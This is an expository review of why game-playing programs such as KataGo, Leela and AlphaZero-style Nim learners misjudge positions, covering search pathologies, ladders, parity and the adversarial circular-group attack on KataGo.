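Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested how well search corrects a strong network's errors in Go. They used 22 endgame problems from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book on the mathematics of Go. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play. Most of the board is settled, and the players are contesting small regions that don't affect one another. Most of the problems have only one or two winning moves.

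An exact solver can handle such positions even when the solution takes more than 60 moves. It works out the value of each region separately and then compares what a move in each would gain, so it rarely has to search through the many possible move orders. KataGo instead evaluates whole board positions with its network and searches from one to the next.

KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58.2% of the problems without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits, averaged over five runs. Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. A much smaller network improved steadily over the same range, but only from 43.6% to about 60%, roughly the strong network's rate without search.

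With 22 problems, each counts for 4.5 percentage points, so a few reversals are enough to produce the decline. The individual problems are more informative than the curve. In problem C.3, K1 is the only winning move, but KataGo didn't settle on it even in searches of more than 200,000 visits. It chose J13, E5 or F11, depending on the search budget. The policy gave J13 a high prior, but its score dropped as the search went on. F11 started with a low prior and became the favourite. K1's score rose for a time and fell again, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to F11.

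KataGo put White's chance of winning below 0.4 after every move. The correct figure is 1 after K1 and 0 after the others, so KataGo underrated the winning move by more than 0.6. It gave losing moves similar scores, and small changes in those scores decided its choice. If it had underrated all the moves by the same amount, it would still have played K1.

In the modified version of problem C.11, where safe stones separate the regions, KataGo switches from a winning move to a losing one when it searches longer. G13, L4, P9 and Q17 all win. After about 1,600 visits, the score of P9 improved and KataGo began to choose it. With more visits, the score fell back and KataGo switched to C5, which loses. The scores of the losing moves stayed high throughout. Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo could not distinguish winning moves from losing ones here, so its correct choice with fewer visits was partly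 luck.

They trace many of the mistakes to long corridors, narrow areas in which several moves have similar values. The network hasn't learned the exact order of those values and often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move, which can change the result of a game decided by half a point. They also tested 125 easier positions in which the solver could identify the most valuable move. With 100 visits, the strong network chose a winning move 97.6% of the time but the most valuable one only 85% of the time. The difference usually doesn't matter, because several moves win.

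The algebra above suggests why searching further doesn't fix this. Many of the positions KataGo reaches still contain the same corridors, so the network's error recurs at the leaves. In the chess endgame described earlier, where Leela ranked Kb3 above d4, about 2,700 visits were enough to confirm the win, but in the hardest Go problems the end of the game is too far away, and there are too many ways to reach it, for search to do the same.

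Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, offer another possible explanation for the decline. They generated artificial games in which they could set the probability that an alternative to a winning move loses. On these games they ran UCT, an early form of MCTS that has no policy network and explores by the UCB1 rule. When every alternative lost, UCT chose worse moves as its search budget grew, under every setting they tried, but the effect almost vanished when half of the alternatives lost.

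They also proved that this can happen even with perfect evaluations if the search explores widely enough. The search then spreads its visits over both good and bad continuations. Deep in the tree, the share of won positions is nearly the same under a winning move as under a losing one, so the average results no longer distinguish the two moves. Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems have few winning moves, like the games in which the effect was strongest. But the connection is a conjecture, because Nguyen and Ramanujan tested only artificial games, and KataGo's search follows its policy network and explores much less evenly.

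### A winning move with few visits

A search can also fail because it devotes too little of its budget to the right move. A well-known example is Plaskett's puzzle, a chess study that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. Grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White starts with the knight check 1.Nf6+ and soon gives up the knight, then a newly promoted queen. White is far behind in material for most of the solution, which ends in mate.

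In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave a corrected version of the puzzle to Stockfish and Leela. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the mate. According to the published version of the paper, 92.4% of those positions followed the capture 1.Nxe3, and only 0.36%, or about 216,000, followed 1.Nf6+. The 2021 version gave these shares as 92.5% and 7.4%, but the published version lists 7.4% only as the probability that Leela's policy gave to 1.Nf6+.

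The policy gave 1.Nxe3 a probability of 15.75%. Under the selection rule described earlier, two moves with equal scores receive visits roughly in proportion to their priors, so the priors alone would have given 1.Nxe3 about twice as many visits as 1.Nf6+. It received more than 250 times as many, so most of the imbalance must have arisen during the search. Leela evaluated every move as losing, and in such positions it favours the move that should make the game last longest. Another part of its network predicts how many moves remain, and its predictions favoured 1.Nxe3.

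Leela's few visits to 1.Nf6+ did not redirect its search. Its predicted line continued with 3.d8=N, promoting the pawn to a knight, instead of the winning 3.Bc2+, which lets Black capture White's other knight. The sacrifice looks bad until the search covers the full mating sequence.

Maharaj and colleagues then played 1.Nf6+ for Leela and let it search from there. It found the mate after about 5.5 million positions, some 25 times as many as it had searched after 1.Nf6+ in the original search. Leela's network and search were therefore good enough to solve the rest of the puzzle. If 1.Nf6+ had kept receiving 0.36% of the visits, the original search would have needed about 1.5 billion positions in total to search 5.5 million after that move.

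Stockfish, which also searches selectively, solved the puzzle after examining nearly 1.9 billion positions. The mate is 29 plies deep, but Stockfish reported a depth of about 40 before finding it. It searches moves late in its list less deeply than the reported figure, and 3.Bc2+ probably came near the end because other moves keep more material. The depth such programs report doesn't guarantee that they have searched every line that far.

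### Shallow traps

The neglected move in Plaskett's puzzle needed a deep search, but MCTS can also miss a refutation only a few plies away. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a move a level-k trap if it lets the opponent force a win within k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies always finds such a trap. In 200 grandmaster games, they found that about 12% of the positions after 47 plies contained a trap of level 5 or less for the player to move.

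Ramanujan and colleagues tested UCT on chess positions with traps at different levels. UCT scores moves from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a move into a trap should score −1. They let UCT examine as many positions as minimax would need.

| Level of the trap | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
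| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT scored the trap below its top-ranked move each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the two scores were almost equal. Ramanujan and colleagues infer that UCT would have even more trouble with moves that lose material without immediately losing the game.

One explanation was that UCT had visited the trap too rarely. A test of this explanation started the search from the position after the trap, so that every visit went there. UCT soon identified the level-3 trap as lost. At level 5, the score stayed above −0.15 even when UCT examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed. At level 7, some runs found the loss after about five times as much search as minimax needed, and several others missed it.

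UCT searched deep enough to reach the refutation in both positions, but it followed attractive lines past that depth without examining the refutation thoroughly. In the level-5 position, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five plies deep. In the level-7 position, it spent about 95% of its time beyond seven plies, in some cases as far as 20.

Averaging makes traps harder for the search to detect. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a trap, of which one wins and the others leave the game level. If the search visits them equally, the trap scores −1/30, or about −0.03. The score approaches −1 only after the search has found the winning reply and concentrated its visits on it. In a level-5 trap, the opponent has to play three strong moves in a row, and the search has to find each of them against every defence.

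*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that MCTS handles shallow traps in Breakthrough, a game in which each side races to get a piece across the board, if the program also records which positions are proven wins or losses. The search then treats a proven loss as a loss instead of averaging it with other results. A good policy network also helps, unless it gives the winning reply a very low prior probability.

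### How these errors differ from a horizon error

A horizon error depends on delaying moves and ends at a depth that an investigator can calculate. An evaluation error comes from a misleading feature of the position, so it should appear wherever that feature does, with or without delaying moves. Extra depth should make little difference until the search gets past the feature. When several moves have nearly equal scores, the program may switch back and forth between them as the search budget grows, as it did in problem C.11.

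When a selective search neglects a move, correcting the error depends more on how often the search visits that move than on its overall depth. The error can persist through a large increase in search budget, then disappear abruptly once the search reaches the line that shows why the move works. Shallow traps are especially easy to distinguish from horizon errors because a minimax search of a few plies finds what a much deeper MCTS search missed.

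Evaluation errors and neglect often occur together because MCTS distributes its visits according to the scores it has found so far. In problem C.3, KataGo underrated K1 and then gave nearly all its visits to other moves. Maharaj and colleagues ran a search from the position after 1.Nf6+, but Husna and Müller don't report a similar search from the position after K1. If White's winning chances rose towards 1 in such a search, neglect would account for much of the failure. If they stayed below 0.4, the evaluation would be the main cause.

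## Context-insensitive errors of a greedy learned policy

A greedy policy plays without search, so extra depth or extra visits cannot correct its errors. Many of them fall in heuristic blind spots.

Blind spots arise because training rewards average performance. Suppose a move is right in 999 of every 1,000 training positions that share a local pattern, but wrong in the other one because of a stone on the far side of the board. A rule based only on the pattern is right 99.9% of the time, and the exception adds so little to the average loss that training barely corrects for it. The same rule is wrong every time on a test that contains only the exceptions. Self-play can make the exceptions even rarer, because a program that has learned to avoid a losing sequence stops producing examples of it.

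A blind-spot error, unlike a horizon error, may have a refutation only one ply away. Wang and colleagues describe Go programs that sometimes failed to detect that a player could capture a very large group on the next move. The positions were slightly unusual, but an intermediate human player would have judged them correctly. The circular groups that KataGo misevaluates are a related case.

### Ladders

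The best-documented blind spot in Go involves the *ladder*, one of the first tactics that beginners learn. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the group with one liberty. The defender plays there, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats, and the ladder zigzags diagonally across the board.

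If the ladder reaches the edge, the defender cannot extend any further and loses the whole group. If it first reaches another of the defender's stones, called a *ladder breaker*, the group connects to that stone and escapes, usually leaving the attacker badly overextended. Each extension and reply takes two plies and moves the ladder one point, alternately sideways and upwards, so one step along the diagonal takes four plies. A breaker 12 rows away therefore decides the outcome of a sequence of about 48 plies. People can follow such a sequence easily because neither side has a real choice.

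Ladders are much harder for self-play programs. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt AlphaZero for Go at Facebook. An early version won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, but its evaluation dropped suddenly in some of them. Tian and colleagues name ladders as one of the weaknesses behind those drops. They then tested a later version on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. Its ladder play improved for long stretches, got worse each time they reduced the learning rate, and recovered, but never became fully reliable. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move generally helped, but mistakes remained.

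Tian and colleagues suspect that the network memorised particular ladders because its architecture doesn't suit the general rule. Facebook AI (2019) adds that each extra length of ladder probably needed extra training. It also blames the search, arguing that a long line has a low probability even if each correct move in it is highly probable. For example, if each move has a probability of 95%, a 48-ply ladder has a probability of about 9%.

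That calculation applies to a search that picks moves at random in proportion to the policy's probabilities. AlphaZero-style programs don't choose at random, so their first visits go straight along the ladder if the policy favours every ladder move. The search goes wrong when the policy gives one of those moves a low probability.

*How LZ reads out ladders*, an amateur experiment by the Go player xela, shows this happening. It tested seven networks from the history of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program separate from the chess program Leela. The networks ranged from 5 to 40 *blocks*, each a group of two layers. In both test positions, White could start a ladder in the lower left corner. The ladder worked in one position, but in the other, different stones in the remaining three corners broke it, so starting it was a mistake.

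| Blocks | Policy for the ladder move when the ladder works | Policy for the same move when the ladder is broken | Choice in the broken position after 2,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (earlier) | 28% | 29% | Another move |
| 5 (later) | 54% | 57% | Another move |
| 6 | 53% | 54% | Another move |
| 10 | 50% | 47% | Ladder |
| 15 | 88% | 93% | Ladder |
| 20 | 78% | 82% | Ladder |
| 40 | 97% | 3% | Another move |

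In six of the seven networks, breaking the ladder changed the policy by no more than five percentage points, and in five of them the probability of the losing move rose. Only the 40-block network responded to the distant stones. These results come from a single pair of positions, and another forum member suggested moving the breaker one point at a time as a stricter test, to see exactly when the network's output changed.

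With search, the three smallest networks corrected their mistake, but the next three did not. After the ladder move, the 10-block network gave Black's escape a probability of only 6%, so the search spent only 34 visits on it. The search stopped partway along the ladder, where the value network still estimated White's chances at 79%. The smaller networks had less selective policies, so their searches went further. The stronger policy therefore made the program play worse in this position, because the search stopped before reaching the moves that would have exposed the mistake.

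A second player in xela's discussion, ez4u, found the same kind of neglect in a later 40-block network. Black had placed a stone in the ladder's path, and White's preferred reply didn't repair the ladder. In 1.3 million visits after that reply, the search tried Black's escape three times. When ez4u played the escape on the board, White's estimated chances fell within about 2,000 visits, so the program could refute White's reply quickly once it searched the escape.

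KataGo handled the same position in 252 visits with a 15-block network. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, its developer, Wu (2020), describes a conventional routine that reads ladders and gives the results to the network as input. It marks the stones that a player can capture in a ladder, now and on the two previous turns, and the moves that would catch an opponent's group. Other inputs mark groups with one, two or three liberties. Wu removed all these Go-specific inputs together, along with two small shortcuts for ending games, and training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the ladder inputs. Wang and colleagues say that the ladder inputs solved KataGo's ladder problem, but point out that a programmer can only add such a routine for a weakness that is already known.

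### Can a ladder error look like a horizon?

A network has a fixed number of layers, which might limit how far it can follow a ladder. In Leela Zero, each layer is a convolution that combines the information at a point with that of its eight neighbours. A block contains two of these layers, so it can carry information at most two points. With one more point for the first layer, a network of b blocks has a reach of

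2b + 1 points

In xela's broken position, the nearest breaker is 12 rows from the ladder move. Five blocks reach 11 points and fall just short, while six reach 13. A five-block network could therefore judge short ladders correctly and long ones no better than chance, with a sharp drop in between. Plotted against the number of plies, its errors would look like those of a search that stops too soon. (The limit is not absolute, since the last policy layer connects every point of the board to every move.)

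The limit would be distance on the board. Each block covers two points along a ladder, which correspond to eight plies rather than a single move. The network would also miss a stone 12 rows away that mattered on the next ply. More blocks would extend its reach, but more visits would not change the policy's output.

The 10-, 15- and 20-block networks still ignored the breaker, even though ten blocks reach 21 points, more than the width of the board. Limited reach therefore can't explain their failures. A more likely cause is that long ladders hardly ever appear in self-play games, because good players seldom play out a losing ladder. If a network has to learn each length separately, as Facebook AI suggests, its accuracy will fall at lengths with few or no training examples. That would also produce more errors on longer ladders.

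Experiments on Leela Zero's 40-block network provide some evidence of how a network judges ladders correctly. In 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a breaker was present, its policy typically gave the ladder move a probability of about 40% without the breaker and 3% with it. Each block produces 256 channels, which are maps of numbers covering the board. Copying one channel in the first five blocks from the position with a breaker into the position without one produced about 80% of the drop in the move's log probability that the breaker causes. The next most influential channel produced about 16%.

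The network therefore registers the breaker early, almost as soon as information from that part of the board can arrive. Five blocks are unlikely to simulate dozens of plies one after another. The channel also stays nearly the same when moving a stone removes the ladder. It seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, and other parts of the network determine whether that stone matters. Those parts are spread widely, and nobody has traced the whole calculation.

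The network's remaining errors are also more consistent with the rarity of the positions than with a search horizon. Its judgments are much less accurate for ladders that have already run unusually far across the board. If the breaker is in the same place, such a ladder has fewer plies left, so it should be easier for a depth-limited search. But half-finished ladders are rare in real games.

A six-block network in xela's test failed even closer to the end. It had followed the working ladder until White was one move from finishing it, but its value network still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. After White played that move, the estimate changed to 100% for White.

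Long sequences can also raise the error rate by giving a player more chances to make a mistake. Wang and colleagues built a Go position in which Black wins by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any other two. KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40% of the time as Black. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is following the rule over a long sequence without a single mistake. An independent 5% chance of error at each of ten decisions would produce that loss rate even with no limit on look-ahead.

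### Nim and parity

Any part of a Nim position can reverse the answer, as one distant stone can in a ladder. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The *nim-sum* of a position gives the result under perfect play. To calculate it, write the heap sizes in binary and add each column without carrying, so that a column gives 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. The player to move loses if the nim-sum is zero and wins otherwise. For heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7:

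1 = 001

3 = 011

5 = 101

7 = 111

nim-sum = 000

From left to right, the columns contain two, two and four ones, so the player to move loses. If the last heap has 6 counters (110) instead of 7, the right-hand column contains three ones. The nim-sum becomes 001 and the player to move wins, for example by taking the single counter in the first heap. Changing one heap always makes a nim-sum of zero nonzero, so every move from a losing position leaves the opponent in a winning position.

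When every heap has one counter, the rule reduces to parity, so an odd number of heaps wins and an even number loses. If a hidden heap is equally likely to be there or not, the visible heaps give no clue to the winner. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, contrast this with chess and Go, where part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. A network can improve at those games by learning roughly correct rules, but in a parity problem a rule that leaves out one heap is no better than guessing.

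Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps, with starting sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The searches used 50, 60 and 100 visits per move. With five heaps, the policy network chose winning moves much more often than a random player. This advantage shrank with six heaps and almost disappeared with seven. The programs still got better at beating their own earlier versions, most clearly with five heaps.

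The value network identified the winner in about 90% of five-heap positions, just over 60% with six heaps and about 50% with seven. With five heaps, exactly one size of the fifth heap gives a nim-sum of zero for any sizes of the first four, so only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move. A network that called every position a win would therefore also be right 90% of the time. On the larger boards it would be right in more than 92% of all positions, so the trained networks did much worse than this simple rule. Self-play doesn't teach them the rule because the winner and the loser of each game take turns to move, which splits the training labels about evenly.

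Individual positions give better evidence of what the policy had learned. From the opening position 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, and the policy gave that move a probability of 97.9%. Removing two counters from the heap of seven leaves 1, 3, 5, 5, 9. The two fives cancel, and the only winning move is to take seven counters from the nine, leaving two. The policy still gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. It had apparently learned to take most or all of the last heap.

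Search did not correct the mistake. After about 4.2 million visits, the winning move had received roughly nine (0.00021%). The value network correctly scored the policy's top move as a loss, at −0.99, and gave the next three moves low scores. A tiny prior only delays search from exploring a move that scores better than the others, so the value network must also have misjudged the position after the winning move.

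In a six-heap position, 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10, the policy again ranked losing moves highest, but its top choice had a probability of only 47.4%. The search found the winning move by 65,536 visits and gave it 99.1% of the visits by 4.2 million. With seven heaps, the policy spread its probability almost evenly over the opening moves, and the value network scored every resulting position near zero. Three of those moves win, but the search identified none of them in 4.2 million visits. This failure differs from the confident mistake on five heaps because the network had no useful rule to misapply.

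Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause. They first replaced the networks with a table that stored a separate policy and value for each five-heap position. The table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's, but its value estimates were no better. Self-play could therefore supply good training targets for the policy, at least on a board small enough for a table to store every position.

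The second experiment changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time and outlast the opponent. The same kind of network learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis conclude that parity was the main obstacle in ordinary Nim. But always taking one counter is a very simple strategy, so this comparison doesn't show whether the obstacle was parity or difficulty in general.

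The choice of network may also have mattered. Zhou and Riis used a recurrent network that processes the heaps in order, although their order has no effect on the game. They leave architectures that ignore order to later work, and say they aimed to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can't master Nim.

They also distinguish a *champion*, which wins from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which plays correctly in every position. A champion may never meet the positions it would misplay. For example, on a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, a program can memorise the opening move, which is to take the whole heap of two and leave an even number of single counters. To play correctly in every position that could follow, it has to determine whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even.

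### Short mates in chess

Zhou and Riis also looked for such gaps in Leela, using one of its large 30-block networks. In one position, White can force mate in two moves (three plies). White sacrifices the queen on g8, Black has to capture it, and a knight gives mate on f7. The policy gave the queen sacrifice a probability of 16% and the immediate knight move 61%. Its top choice put the knight on the right square but too early, so a greedy policy would have missed the mate.

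The value network scored the position after the queen sacrifice at +0.588 and the one after the knight move at −0.276. When Leela searched, it switched to the sacrifice after 11 positions and confirmed the mate after 15. The policy and value network also disagreed in an artificial pawn ending in which the side that runs out of safe waiting moves loses. The policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, while the value network rated the winning move far higher. Choosing the move with the best value after one ply would have avoided both mistakes.

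Search didn't always correct the policy's errors. In a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced mate in five (nine plies). The policy gave 35.9% to a check on a5 and 16.5% to the winning move, which goes to c2 without giving check. The value network scored the two moves almost equally, at 0.29 and 0.27, so it did not offset the policy's preference. Leela still had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions. According to Zhou and Riis, a conventional program would typically find it almost at once.

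Leela's training plausibly explains these oversights. Checks are often good and queen sacrifices usually lose, so a policy that follows those tendencies will do well on average. Zhou and Riis tested only a few selected positions, which show that the network can miss a short forced mate but not how often it does. They also did not trace the policy's preferences to particular features, so it is unclear which rule caused the errors.

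### Missing information

Some errors that look like blind spots occur because the network never received the information it needed. In chess, for example, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Whether a move allows that draw depends on earlier positions, which the current board doesn't show.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million human games. The largest version had 270 million parameters and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess. It evaluated each legal move with the network and did not build a search tree.

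The network's input described the current position, including castling rights and the count for the fifty-move rule, but not earlier positions, so it could not distinguish a position's first occurrence from its third. Ruoss and colleagues added a check outside the network that scored a move as a draw if it would immediately complete a threefold repetition. This prevented the last mistake in the sequence, but the network still couldn't plan several moves ahead to avoid a repetition.

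Training cannot remove this error. Suppose two games reach the same position by different routes, and a move wins in one but allows a draw by repetition in the other. The network receives identical inputs and gives identical outputs, so it must misjudge the move in at least one of the games. A ladder breaker, by contrast, is visible on the board. Leela Zero's 40-block network got the right answer from the same input, so the smaller networks failed because of learning or capacity.

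An added input can cure an error either by supplying a fact the network couldn't have calculated or by saving it a calculation, so the cure alone doesn't show which was missing. KataGo's ladder inputs save the network a calculation, since a program could work them out from the stones on the board. AlphaZero's chess input includes the last eight positions and how often each has occurred, a history the network couldn't calculate from the current position alone. Zhou and Riis gave their Nim networks only the current heaps. Past moves don't matter in Nim once the heaps are known, so missing history can't explain those networks' errors.

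Chess networks without search have continued to improve. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, a 2024 paper by Monroe and Chalmers, introduced a transformer called Chessformer that represents the relations between squares more flexibly. It matched Ruoss and colleagues' network in playing strength and puzzle-solving with about a thirtieth of the computation, and clearly outperformed AlphaZero's network with about an eighth.

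A high rating doesn't rule out blind spots, because positions that rarely arise in games barely affect it. The rating also depends on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 against people on Lichess but 2299 against other programs.

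## The circular-group failure in Go

KataGo plays better than any human, yet it loses to a program that amateurs can beat. The weaker program wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. KataGo searches before every move, and its estimate of its chances of winning often stays high until it is about to lose the ring. Most of the evidence points to a learned rule that gives wrong answers for rings, although such a late collapse looks like a horizon error.

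### How KataGo loses a ring

Stones of one colour connect along the lines of the board, and the opponent captures a connected group by filling its last liberty (an adjacent empty point). A group is permanently safe if it has two *eyes*, separate empty points that it surrounds, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group under attack that lacks two eyes has to connect to a safe group or capture some of the surrounding stones. When two such groups surround each other, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured first.

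A group forms a ring when its stones make a closed loop around an area. Small rings are common because the stones around a single eye often form one, but Wu estimates that large rings with no other source of safety arise in fewer than one game in a thousand.

Wang and colleagues trained a program, here called the attacker, to produce them. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using KataGo's own policy network to predict the replies. This took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker remained a poor player in general and ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

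In one analysed game, KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move and estimates its winning chances at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounds those surrounding stones and, over more than 100 moves, leads KataGo to connect them in a ring. Just before move 189, KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. It plays elsewhere, and the attacker's next move makes the capture unavoidable.

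The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. The attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it hadn't trained against either.

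### More search helps slowly

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. From 4,096 visits upwards, each tenfold increase in search lowered the attacker's win rate by only about seven percentage points. With 50 games at each of the two highest settings, chance could explain the difference between 82% and 72%, but not the larger fall from 95.7%.

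Better judgment of rings may account for only part of this fall. The attacker predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. With more search, KataGo might also build fewer rings for reasons unrelated to how well it judges them. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the attacker lost. In four of them, the attacker missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out with moves that it might have played anyway to secure its lead.

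To measure judgment more directly, Pelrine went through games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the attacker. In each game he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits in those positions. They tested ten of them first, then six in which the capture was only three moves away.

| Visits | Correct in the ten positions | Correct in the six positions |
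|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo solved the last of the six positions with 2.5 million visits, but not with one million. The capture was equally close in all six, so distance alone doesn't explain why some needed at least 20 times as much search as others. In five harder positions, from games that the attacker had won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

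### Confidence until the last move

In a typical loss, KataGo predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the attacker captures the circular group. In some games it swings wildly before settling.

A search that stops too soon would produce this pattern, because the score drops suddenly once the capture comes within range. A wrong rule in the value network would produce much the same pattern. Suppose the network scores every position as a win while the ring is on the board, and scores positions correctly after the ring is captured. The search then detects the loss only in lines that continue past the capture. Early in the game it examines few or no such lines, so its average score stays high. Near the end many lines reach the capture, and the average falls. The timing of the collapse still depends on the search, even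 though the evaluation causes the error.

Without tree search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games, so the fault can't come only from where that search stops. A capture one move away is well within the range of a search with thousands of visits. If KataGo still predicts a win after such a search, it must be misjudging the ring or giving too few visits to the lines in which the ring is captured.

The number of moves between KataGo's deciding mistake and the capture affects how well the attack works. Partway through its training, the attacker relied on large groups with few liberties, most of them not rings, which it could capture almost immediately. This beat KataGo without search but almost never with 4,096 visits. The attacker's later rings, which did beat KataGo with search, usually left at least three moves between the mistake and the capture. The gap averaged 6.4 moves in a sample of 25 wins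 against 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the fully trained attacker against ten million visits. The attacker had apparently learned to hide the capture from a stronger search, but the attack still depended on KataGo misjudging the ring in the meantime.

### Counting liberties round a ring

The failure depends on the shape of the group. Wang and colleagues built a position with a doomed ring of stones, then broke the ring by swapping the colours of two adjacent stones. The swap did not change the score, the fate of any group, the liberty counts or the best next moves. In a second pair, from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone, which altered the score by at most a point. Without search, many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards in each pair very differently. The group was equally close to capture on both boards, so a limit on how far the network looks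 ahead would not explain the difference.

Wu has proposed a rule that would. Writing as lightvector, in *Ars Technica article about go*, he suggests that the network walks along a group in every direction and adds up the liberties or eyes it finds until it reaches the ends. A convolutional network could do this by passing numbers from each stone to its neighbours, layer by layer. Let ℓ(s) be the number of liberties next to stone s. The message that s sends to a neighbour t is then

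m(s→t) = ℓ(s) + the sum of m(u→s) over the neighbours u of s other than t

and the total at s is

L(s) = ℓ(s) + the sum of m(u→s) over all neighbours u of s

Here "neighbours" means adjacent stones of the same group. Leaving out t prevents a stone from sending a neighbour's count straight back to it. If the group branches like a tree, this counts everything once, except empty points that touch two of the group's stones. In a ring, a count can still return to its starting point from the other side.

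In an open chain of 15 stones with three liberties, each next to a different stone, the messages stop at the ends, so every stone reaches a total of three after at most 14 steps and stays there. Adding one stone with no liberties of its own can join the two ends into a ring of 16. After 16 steps, the messages reaching the new stone from each direction have gone once round the ring, and each direction contributes a count of three, for a total of six. The total at that stone is 12 after 32 steps and 18 after 48. A 40-block network has enough layers for five laps, which would give a total of 30 and make the group look very safe, although it still has only three liberties.

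To count a ring correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu argues that training does little to teach it this harder method, because the simple one works in more than 99.9% of ordinary games. Even when a large ring occurs, the inflated count often gives the right answer, because many such groups live. Two points that would not be real eyes in an ordinary group can become real when a ring connects the stones around them.

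In an online discussion of the attack, one participant doubted that this could fully explain the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supported his explanation. KataGo misjudged the positions when the surrounding group closed into a ring, but judged them correctly when he broke the ring and kept the inner group surrounded. Whether the liberties were inside or outside made no difference. He was more than 70% confident that the general idea was right, though not necessarily the details.

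KataGo's input directly marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the correct count when a ring is nearly dead. If its estimate stays high until one move before the capture, an inflated liberty count must be outweighing those marks, or the network must be misjudging something else, plausibly eyes. If it counted a ring's only eye twice, the group would appear to have two eyes, which would make it safe however few liberties it had.

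Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared activations for positions with and without a ring across its 41 layers, counting the input layer as layer 1 and the 40 blocks after it as layers 2 to 41. At layer 26, breaking the ring changed two or three of the 256 channels across the whole board. There was no comparable change in earlier layers. The change was weaker when the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared in a control pair where the ring was already broken in both positions. The same channels also differed between the original network and one that had since trained on rings.

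This shows that the network responds to the ring itself, but not that it counts liberties twice. By layer 26, information can travel 51 points, far enough to go all the way round most rings, so double counting could have happened by then. But the channels might equally record who is winning, in which case they would also change across the whole board when the evaluation changed. Wang and colleagues say the cause may lie earlier, since the retrained network begins to differ sharply from the original around layer 21. Unlike the ladder experiments, their work compared activations without copying them from one position into the other, so the channels' effect on the evaluation is unknown.

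### Retraining KataGo

Adding ring positions to KataGo's training did not fix the problem, which suggests that their rarity was not the only cause. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. Wu picked these by hand and included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 6% of its games against KataGo without search and none of 400 against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

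Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test with a KataGo network from May 2024, which had trained on rings for more than twice as long. A new attacker used larger, longer rings to beat it in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

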